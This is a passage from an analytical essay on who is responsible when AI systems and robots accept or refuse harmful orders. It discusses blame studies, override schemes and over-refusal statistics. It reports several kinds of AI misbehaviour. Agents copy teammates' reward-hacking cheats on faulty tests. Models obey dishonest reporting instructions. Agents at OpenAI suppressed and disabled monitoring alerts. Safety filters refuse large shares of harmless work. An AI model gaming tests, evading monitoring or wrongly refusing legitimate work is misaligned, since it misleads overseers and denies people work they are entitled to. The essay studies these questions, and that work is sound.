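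Cogley treats punishment similarly. People defend punishing humans on the grounds that it deters, restores trust, expresses condemnation or educates the offender. Educating a human may require the pain of guilt, but a robot could learn without it. Disabling or destroying a robot to condemn what it did could therefore serve the same purposes, although Cogley marks the word "punishment" with an asterisk because punishment in the strict sense has to harm someone. He thinks people who feel cheated because the robot does not suffer should distrust that feeling.

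After the crate falls, the employer condemns the robot, and the robot revises its estimates of crate weights. An engineer could get the same result by recalibrating it. Cogley himself says that designers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone points out a wrong, without punishment. This is very close to Strawson's objective attitude, in which we manage others instead of resenting them. The packer gets a safer robot, but no acknowledgement from anyone who understands what a broken leg is like.

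Besides punishing the robot, Cogley would punish programmers and commanders who acted wrongly, in proportion to their responsibility. But a company could easily use the robot's public punishment to end an inquiry before anyone asked about the people involved.

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) also argues that people can hold AI systems responsible by extending the ways they already respond to one another. He notes that courts fine companies, although a company is unlikely to respond to punishment as a person would. He concedes that this departs from the robust kind of responsibility we ascribe to humans, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are. The comparison with companies is also limited, because a fine influences a company only through the people who own and run it, who want to keep the money. The crate robot has no money,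 so its owner would pay the fine.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, giving an AI agent only those that solve a practical problem. This avoids the question of what machines deserve. The model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and, if its owners do not appear, sell it to pay for the damage it did. This does not require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could likewise seize the money an AI agent uses to operate, or "arrest" its software, as long as the agent has a registered identity by which people can find it.

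This would give liability law a defendant when an agent has no owner, like the "wolves" in the Harvard researchers' comparison with animals. It adds little in the warehouse, where the robot has an owner and its scrap value might not cover the packer's medical bills. The proposal is less convincing when it extends to culpability without consciousness. A society can let victims claim a robot's assets, but as with the general's blank check, deciding that the robot is to blame does not make it so.

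*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to making the robot answer for accepting the order. It describes people, agents and tools as parties that exchange promises, and makes whoever receives a request responsible for accepting it. The agent must also remedy any harm to third parties, which a robot without money cannot do. The end user keeps final responsibility for having used the service at all. The packer would still have to ask the supervisor or her employer for an answer.

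### What the designers take on

In a reply to critics that Adam Poulsen wrote with colleagues, the Andersons say designers and builders should take the blame when a machine behaves unethically. Poulsen proposes in the same reply that machines should have only "limited moral freedom", which means making moral choices within situations that people have fixed beforehand.

There is good reason to look to the designers, because if the robot accepted the crate because it estimated weight from size, only they could have found and corrected the fault. But wanting to take the blame does not make them culpable. If they tested the robot with proper care, they owe the packer an explanation but do not deserve his resentment, for the same reason that a careful general does not become guilty by agreeing in advance to take the blame for whatever happens.

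Designers of a robot that judges orders also make moral choices that a forklift's designers never face. If they make it more cautious, it will drop fewer crates but refuse more safe loads. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a paper on planning by machines that may depart from their orders, points out that moral frameworks disagree about when departing is right. A robot that weighs expected harms might carry the oxygen because a patient's life is worth a small risk to the packer's leg, while one that may never endanger someone without his consent would refuse. The designers should be able to defend their choice to both the packer and the patient.

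Under the paper's proposal, agents could also reinterpret an order or modify it safely. The crate robot might unpack the equipment and make two trips, which would be a good solution if the supervisor knew about it. But if the robot did this without telling her and damaged the equipment while unpacking it, she would have lost control of a job she thought she was directing.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for the law of compensation, would have courts decide whether designers were careless by asking whether they built specific safeguards into the system, rather than whether they could have predicted a particular failure. These safeguards include previews of what an agent is about to do, approval of risky steps, and a display of how confident the system is. A robot that showed "180 kilograms, low confidence" would give the supervisor a reason to weigh the crate. Leaving out such a display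 is a specific choice that somebody made, so it is easier to assign blame for it than for failing to predict an unforeseeable error. A designer who included every safeguard would still be blameless if an unexpected error got past them.

### Insisting after a refusal

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a supervisor may override some of the robot's refusals if she shows that she has the authority and accepts liability. They regard machines, even autonomous ones, as tools that extend people's will. In their view, a user should therefore be able to make a machine violate a norm if she understands that it will do so and accepts liability.

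The robot's reasons must suit the refusal. If the robot refuses on grounds of safety, it has to supply a safety analysis. If it refuses on ethical or legal grounds, it has to name the norm and explain why the norm exists, and the user has to contest this in a structured dialogue. Their scheme permits these overrides:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
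| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

A supervisor who overrides the robot in this way has both control and knowledge. The general signs the blank check before anyone knows what the weapon will do, whereas the supervisor has just read that this crate is 40 kilograms too heavy and may fall. If she insists without a good enough reason, she is culpable for the packer's injury, and the robot's records will show it. This is the best defense of the first remedy against the charge that it only moves the responsibility gap.

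A robot's refusal works only if the supervisor takes its reasons seriously. If a robot often refused wrongly, supervisors would learn to override it without reading those reasons, much as the Therac-25's operator learned to ignore its messages. An employer that kept using such a robot would share the blame.

The crate example also shows that the table can give several answers for one order. An excessive load could damage the robot, in which case the supervisor may override the refusal in an emergency. It might also break workplace safety law, in which case she may override the refusal at any time. But Slavkovik and colleagues note that an industrial robot working beyond its specifications becomes unreliable and might endanger workers, in which case she is not allowed to override the refusal at all. It is sensible to apply the strictest answer, which would require her to send the packer away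 before insisting, as a careful supervisor would.

If the robot mistakenly reports a danger to people nearby, a strict rule prevents her from overriding the refusal, however badly the hospital needs the oxygen. The table does not cover harm that the refusal does to someone else. A second authorised person could check the facts and correct the robot's mistake without accepting a danger to the packer on his behalf.

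The treatment of ethical refusals is a more serious weakness. Slavkovik and colleagues forbid overriding a refusal based on danger to bystanders, partly because bystanders cannot consent to the risk as an operator can. Yet one of their examples of an ethical refusal is an assistant that will not send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The victims have not consented either, but the table allows the user to override the refusal. The shop manager who orders an agent to reject valid refunds could also override its refusal after arguing with it and accepting liability, but neither step protects customers who never learn that they were cheated.

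Who bears the harm would be a better test for allowing overrides than which kind of norm the order breaks. In another of the paper's examples, a robot refuses to bring beer to an alcoholic. Under this test, he could override it because he mainly risks his own health. A passenger hurrying to hospital could also make a robot taxi perform an illegal U-turn on an empty street, but nobody could make a machine defraud strangers. Some cases would remain hard, since an alcoholic's drinking may also harm his family, but the test would consistently apply the paper's reason for protecting bystanders.

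Even if the supervisor accepts liability, she does not own the robot, so she may have no right to risk damaging it. Slavkovik and colleagues ask who does have that right. An employee may also be unable to pay for a serious injury, or may press the button because her manager has told her to get the crate out by noon. Her agreement can settle how she and her employer share the cost, but the packer did not agree to it, so he should keep whatever claims he has against the employer and the manufacturer.

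*Acting with AI* describes a related transfer. If a system gives its user a meaningful way to review its actions and she knowingly switches it to autonomous mode, the switch is recorded as a "user-authorized relaxation of control". This is closer to the general's signature than to an override of one refusal, because the user gives up her checks before she knows which action will need them. She is to blame if switching was foolish, but she knows much less about any particular harm than the supervisor who insists on the crate.

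### Whom people blame

The first studies of whether people blame computers were small. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students. Of these, 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, but only six students (21%) consistently held computers responsible.

Later experiments varied how much the machine decided. In one, by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself, though Hellström's summary does not give the sample size. Cogley describes an experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told players that they had found too few objects. 65% of participants held Robovie at least partly accountable, while none said this of a vending machine. Most believed that Robovie was acting on its own, although the experimenters were controlling it remotely.

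Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whether blame depends on who chooses the harmful means. In one experiment, about 160 people from the UK and the US read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and rated blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 on average and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. The ratings barely changed when the AI also had its own goal.

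In another version, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants then blamed the human more, whether or not the AI had specified the crime. A further experiment added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. This lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the user's request was innocent, but hardly changed those for the AI. People seem to divide blame among the humans and rate the machine separately. If so, they would blame the supervisor heavily for ordering the robot to carry that particular crate, but somewhat less if they learned that the developer had neglected safety tests.

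None of these studies shows how people judge a machine that does nothing while someone gets hurt, which is what the patient would accuse the robot of doing. Scheutz and Malle come closer in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* They asked 199 people about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. A repairman or a repair robot could divert it into a single miner, killing him but slowing the train enough to save the four. On average, participants gave 41.6 out of 100 points of blame for diverting the train and 21.5 for doing nothing, with no significant difference between the repairman and the robot.

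An earlier study by Malle and colleagues used a slightly different story and found a clear difference. A human got 60 points for acting and 12 for doing nothing, while a robot got 40 and 29. In that story the single miner's death was a side effect of saving the others, whereas in the later one it was the means of saving them. Scheutz and Malle suspect this explains why the results changed, but admit the earlier wording was ambiguous. Neither robot had refused an order, so the studies are only weak evidence of how people would judge a wrongful refusal.

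*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) studied cars in which one driver steers and the other should step in to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In three studies, 786, 779 and 973 participants in the United States read about crashes that killed pedestrians and rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

If the second driver wrongly took over from one who was driving safely, participants mostly blamed the driver who took over, and they treated humans and machines alike. A supervisor who overrides a sound refusal resembles that driver. When the first driver instead made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants in the first two studies blamed the machine less than the human, whichever had been steering. In the second study, the car or its maker received 76 points when the machine drove alone,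 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it, and 49 when a human drove and the machine was supposed to step in.

That last arrangement most resembles the first outcome in the warehouse, where a human gives a bad order and the robot fails to refuse it. People might then place little blame on the developer, even if it designed the check badly. Awad and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about juries and suggest that governments may need to set safety standards directly. The difference in blame between humans and machines disappeared in their third study, where drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, so it may not hold for every kind of decision.

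*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car was autonomous than when a human was driving. It also cites evidence that people hold the occupants of fully automated cars responsible, partly because they expect occupants to foresee possible harm.

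Kneer and Christen's experiment bears on Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone to punish when robots do harm. Participants assigned almost the same total responsibility whether the pilot was a human or an AI, but those in the United States and Germany rated the general's moral responsibility clearly above the midpoint of the scale only if he had sent the AI. Kneer and Christen mention another experiment in which superiors avoided more punishment by delegating to machines than by delegating to people.

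### Blamed and blameworthy

These ratings do not show who deserves blame, and it is unclear what participants mean when they blame a machine. Awad and colleagues suggest that they may want to punish the machine or the company behind it, or may mean only that the machine caused the harm, as we might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. Kneer and Christen tried to rule out this last meaning by asking about causal responsibility first. Their participants still held the AI morally responsible, perhaps because they imagined that it had intentions, or because it is easier to think about a complicated system as if it did.

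Judgements also shift with details that should not matter, such as whether people judge the robot or a human first. In the mine study, 33% of participants who judged the robot first thought it wrong for the robot to divert the train, compared with 24% of those who had judged a human first. Participants also read a short story that tells them what everyone did and often what they intended, while in a real warehouse much of the dispute would be about whether the supervisor could have known the weight.

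Agreement about whom to blame would not show who is responsible either. Everyone might blame the supervisor and be wrong, if the label she checked was false. Carro and Lagnado call their work descriptive, and, as Kraaijeveld argued, wanting to punish someone does not justify punishing them. Kneer and Christen write that nobody defends blaming robots, but Cogley does, at least for future robots. He bases his case on what those robots could do, not on a poll.

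The findings are more useful for predicting how people will behave once they know where blame tends to fall. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers may leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine takes the blame. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that a supervisor in the warehouse could expect less blame if she told the robot to clear the loading bay and let it pick up the crate by itself, even if she knew just as well that the crate was too heavy. If she worded the order vaguely to avoid blame, she deserves more of it.

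## How well machines tell harmful orders from harmless ones

If a supervisor overrides a robot's refusal and someone is injured as a result, she is clearly to blame only if such refusals are usually right. If most earlier refusals were mistakes, she can say that she reasonably assumed this one was too.

### Two errors and rare harms

A machine that judges its orders can make two kinds of error. It can carry out an order it should have refused (harmful compliance) or refuse an order that was harmless (over-refusal). Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, as the designers of Matthias's cancer program did.

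When harmful orders are rare, most of a machine's refusals can be wrong even if it seldom refuses harmless orders. Suppose, for example, that a company gives its AI agents 100,000 orders, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and the agents refuse 95% of the harmful orders and 1% of the harmless ones. They would refuse 95 of the 100 harmful orders and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of their 1,094 refusals, about 9%, would be correct.

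In general, if *h* is the share of orders that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful orders that the machine refuses, and *f* the share of harmless orders that it refuses, then:

correct share of refusals = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

If the agents refused every harmful order, the share of their refusals that were correct would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting over-refusal from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. The share also depends on how common harmful orders are. With over-refusal still at 1%, 91% of refusals would be correct if one order in ten were harmful, and 99% would be in a laboratory test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless orders. An impressive test result may therefore be a poor guide to how far a supervisor should trust a refusal at work.

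Letting a machine refuse orders can be worthwhile even if most of its refusals are wrong. In the example, the company accepts about ten wrongful refusals for each harmful order it stops. This is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal wastes a minute and a harmful order breaks someone's leg, but not if each wrongful refusal delays oxygen for a hospital.

Only 5 of the nearly 99,000 orders that the agents accept are harmful, so their acceptances are far more reliable than their refusals. This weakens the hope that refusals will make blame clearer, because a supervisor can defend overriding a refusal by citing all the mistaken ones, or defend relying on an acceptance by citing how rarely accepted orders are harmful.

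### Dishonest orders to people and to machines

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested both the people who give orders and the machines that receive them. In one experiment, 597 people each reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

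The others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write down which number the machine should report for each roll. About 50% were honest when they trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples: an honest set, a set that always reported a six, and one in between. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

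The dial lets people profit from a lie without asking for one, much as a supervisor might word an order vaguely to avoid blame. A machine that checks only its orders would miss the lie, since "maximize profit" contains nothing to refuse. It would also have to check whether the report it was about to make was false.

Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for a language model. People requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and did not request more of it from the model than from the human agents. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed instructions. Both people and the models almost always complied when told to be honest, but many people reported honestly even when told to cheat on every die roll. The models usually cheated when told to do so. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of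 these instructions, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%.

The models did somewhat better when declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across both tasks, people obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions, while the models obeyed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

Adding a warning to the models' instructions usually reduced cheating. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of each user's instructions. But someone has to foresee the harm and write such a ban for every task. The main argument for giving machines moral sensitivity was that it would cover unforeseen harms, but in these experiments the models were weakest without task-specific rules. However, the experiments used models that are now old, and nobody in them lost more than a little money.

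### What current models refuse

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports how often several models answered harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. The harmful requests clearly broke Anthropic's rules, and the harmless ones concerned sensitive subjects but deserved an answer. Both sets covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model by itself and in its chat application, which adds standing instructions about safety.

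| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | The same, in the chat application | Harmless requests refused, model alone | The same, in the chat application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

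The standing instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. At these rates, if Fable 5.1 received 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the instructions would stop about five more harmful requests and make the model refuse about 340 more harmless ones. Fewer than a quarter of its refusals would then be correct. The share is probably higher in practice, because most everyday requests are less sensitive than the ones Anthropic chose.

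Anthropic ran these tests without the separate filters that it places around its released models, which can make a system refuse far more often. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside evaluators tested Fable 5, released in June 2026, it refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The system flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and passed them to an older model. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions in those two fields. Since the model alone refused almost no harmless requests in Anthropic's test, the filters probably caused most of these refusals.

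*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to avoid blocking harmless work by mistake. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that its cybersecurity filters would still block some harmless work, because the model had become better at hacking. A developer that knowingly makes this choice owes an explanation to the people whose work it blocks, even if the choice was right.

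Other results from September 2026 show that models that make fewer of one error often make more of the other, though not always. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares models working as agents without the extra filters. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. OpenAI, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding both errors. In OpenAI's tests designed to elicit prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

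Astra still failed to refuse about one such request in twelve. OpenAI also warned, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. These figures also date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

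### Training a robot to refuse

A robot that can refuse physical orders must also judge their risk. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces a benchmark called Empathic Ethical Disobedience to compare ways of training a robot to do this. The benchmark is a simulation, with no real robot or human partner. At each step, the robot receives a command and an imprecise estimate of the command's risk. It can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative.

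A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands. Refusing whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold cut this to 25.8%, and 91% of those refusals were justified. A robot trained by trial and error caused harm on only 0.5% of them, but it refused almost twice as often as the robot using the threshold, and only 78% of its refusals were justified.

Kuzmenko and Shvai then compared four versions of this training. They tested each version with the kinds of simulated partner used in training, and again under stress, with unfamiliar partners and changes such as less accurate risk estimates. Each cell gives the ordinary result first and the stress result second.

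| Training method | Risky commands that led to harm | Refusals per episode | Simulated trust, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trial and error | 1.7%, 9.9% | 14.2, 27.9 | 0.94, 0.46 |
| The same, with a memory of earlier steps | 1.9%, 11.4% | 16.6, 25.5 | 0.97, 0.56 |
| Designers block unsafe actions | 1.3%, 8.3% | 15.6, 31.2 | 0.99, 0.58 |
| Training sets a limit on harm | 1.5%, 8.9% | 16.9, 30.1 | 0.97, 0.46 |

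According to the paper's abstract, blocking unsafe actions "eliminates unsafe compliance", but the rate of unsafe compliance in its own results was 1.3%, and 8.3% under stress. These figures also leave out risky commands that the robot obeyed without anything going wrong. Under stress, every method produced both more harm and more refusals, so a robot that refuses more often is not necessarily safer.

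When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the robot's ability to ask questions or suggest alternatives, harm under ordinary conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. A robot that can ask what is in a crate, for example, does not have to choose at once between dropping it and refusing to move it.

The trust scores are less informative. Their formula lowers trust when a command leads to harm and raises it when the robot explains a refusal, but it does not lower trust when the robot refuses a harmless command. The simulation therefore cannot show how quickly a real supervisor would lose patience with such refusals.

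Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, to rate robots in short written scenarios. In one, a supervisor orders a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Across all ten scenarios, robots that complied averaged 2.84 out of 7 for trust. Robots that refused and expressed concern averaged 6.11, and those that refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly, averaged 6.20. But every scenario involved an obvious danger, so the ratings show that people like correct refusals, but not how they react to mistaken ones.

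### Agents that copy their teammates

All these tests examine one machine at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned that answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents that could not finish a task to stop and explain why. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or openly decline.

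When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both results come from GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. In a later experiment, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% when the record showed no accepted cheat to 86% when it showed one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%.

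An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests two explanations, that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and that any visible cheat shows them a method. In networks of 256 agents where nobody labelled the work as accepted, 30% were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

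Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test. But it refused malicious requests least often of the models in Anthropic's comparison of agents. A machine can evidently be very good at resisting one kind of wrong and relatively poor at resisting another, so a buyer can't judge from a single score how far to trust it.

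Vaid's experiments were limited to programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Even so, they affect who is to blame when a team of agents goes wrong. A developer that tested Luna alone would have found that it usually obeyed the rule, and might have thought its behaviour in a team unforeseeable. That excuse has been much weaker since November 2026, at least for software, because companies now know what kind of failure to expect and some precautions against it.

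### Orders the tests leave out

Many harmful projects consist of orders that are harmless on their own. A shop manager might tell the machine that handles her refunds to ask for receipts on Monday, to shorten the deadline for claims on Tuesday and to stop answering the phone on Wednesday. Each order is ordinary, but together they may prevent customers with valid claims from getting their money. A test that presents one request at a time cannot show whether a machine would recognize this kind of harm.

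Some developers have started to test whether models recognise harm that emerges gradually. Anthropic used 16 scenarios about covert influence campaigns, with ten conversations for each. The harmful purpose emerges over the conversation, and individual tasks, such as editing text or sorting posts, may look innocent. Anthropic's reviewers, who examined conversations on many subjects, found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended and did not always keep to its own judgement in a long conversation. OpenAI says that Astra's improvements extend to cases where the danger lies in the wider context. But a conversation is short compared with months of work in a shop, where a refund agent may no longer have Monday's order in its memory by Wednesday.

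Moral disagreement is harder to test because a test needs a set of correct answers. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic, which calls its grading deliberately conservative, counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A needle exchange worker might well give the same advice. Part of the measured error is therefore a disagreement about what counts as a good answer, like the dispute over whether a care robot should bring an elderly man his fourth glass of wine.

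Written tests also tend to contain the facts that matter, but a machine at work often lacks them. The refund agent cannot see whether a customer's camera arrived broken, and the warehouse robot may have only a false label to go by. Better moral judgement would not supply the missing facts. It may be easier to find someone to blame for the resulting errors than for errors of judgement, because somebody wrote the false label or decided not to give the robot a scale.

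### The comparison with human subordinates

Defenders of moral machines can reply that these standards are too strict. Nobody expects a clerk or a soldier to recognise every harmful order, so a machine should be compared with the person who would otherwise have received the order. Formosa and Ryan similarly argued that self-driving cars need only improve on human drivers.

The reply is right about the standard, but there is little evidence that machines meet it. Of the experiments described here, only those of Köbis and colleagues gave the same orders to people and machines. The people did much better, but still carried out at least a quarter of the fully dishonest instructions. Current models may well do better than that. Fable 5.1's 94.67% does not prove that they do, because Anthropic used different requests and did not test how many of them people would have refused. Vaid points to research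 showing that people, too, break rules more often after seeing others do so, though this does not establish that they would do it as readily as Luna did.

In many workplaces, there is no human subordinate to compare the machine with. If a shop would otherwise use software that rejects whatever customer claims the manager tells it to, an agent that refuses even half of the manager's dishonest orders protects some customers, provided it does not refuse too many honest orders.

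When a machine replaces a person, the comparison should cover more than error rates. A thousand shops that use the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas clerks in different shops make different ones. Köbis and colleagues add that machines make delegation easier and therefore more common, so total cheating could rise even if machines obeyed dishonest orders no more often than people do.

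A machine that makes as many mistakes as a person could still cause more harms for which nobody is culpable. If a manager asks in good faith for lower refund costs and a clerk decides to cheat customers, the clerk is culpable. If a machine makes the same decision, there is no clerk to blame, the manager may have a good excuse, and the developer may have tested the machine carefully.

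## Whether human supervisors have enough control to be fairly blamed

Limiting a machine's autonomy keeps people responsible only if the people left in charge can influence what happens. Suppose a shop replaces its clerks with an AI agent and pays an employee to check the agent's decisions, so that there is someone to blame if it cheats a customer. If she has ten seconds for each decision and sees only the agent's own summary, she has the authority to reverse a bad decision but almost no chance of recognising one, so it would be unfair to blame her for missing it.

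### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. They may follow its advice when it is wrong, or overlook a problem because it gave no warning. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two times in three, although their other instruments showed it was wrong.

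Automated advice can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

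A supervisor's attention also fades. In an experiment the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained that better machines can make this worse, because designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to take over when the machine fails. That person then spends long periods with little to do, gets out of practice, and has to act at the most difficult moment.

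These findings complicate Aristotle's view that careless people had the power to take care. A supervisor can put her phone away, but she can't stay fully alert for eight hours just by trying. Whoever set the length of her shift had more control over a lapse in her attention than she did.

### How often oversight corrects errors

A supervisor improves a machine's decisions only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, and let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that she catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. She improves accuracy only if:

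*ed* > (1 − *e*)*w*

If a machine is wrong in 20 of 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches half of these errors, she corrects 10. If she also reverses 3% of the 980 correct decisions, she adds about 29 errors. To correct more errors than she adds, she would have to reverse fewer than 10 of the correct decisions, or about 1%. The more accurate the machine, the harder it is for her to improve on it, though her supervision may still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she adds.

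In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

Governments have nevertheless relied heavily on oversight. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. People are poor at judging when an algorithm's output is wrong, and explanations of the output do not reliably help. Green's more serious criticism is that the policies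 make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm's use.

One study of a real public service is more encouraging. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored each child's risk, and a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had taken the call themselves and could look up the family's records. The employee who sees only the agent's summary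 has no such independent information, and that may matter more than how conscientious she is.

People supervise AI agents differently as they get used to them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to watch the agent and stop it when needed, rather than approve each step. This is reasonable if they notice trouble in time.

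Supervisors' control also depends on monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A supervisor whose monitoring an agent has disabled is in a worse position than one who has stopped paying attention, because trying harder would not help.

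### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people may blame a human operator who had little control over it. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots did make errors, and much of the public discussion was about those. But years of flying with automation had given them little practice at controlling an airliner by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just when the instruments had become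 unreliable.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) worry about workers with even less power. Companies that advertise a system as autonomous often depend on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators to correct its mistakes. These workers are largely invisible while the system works, but they may face liability when it fails.

A moral crumple zone differs from a responsibility gap in that someone is blamed who deserves only part of the blame or none of it. It can hide a gap, if nobody deserves the rest of the blame, or it can protect a manager who is at fault. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the operator could see and do, and what the people who decided how the operator would work could see and do.

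### A test car in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 had one person at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in November 2019.

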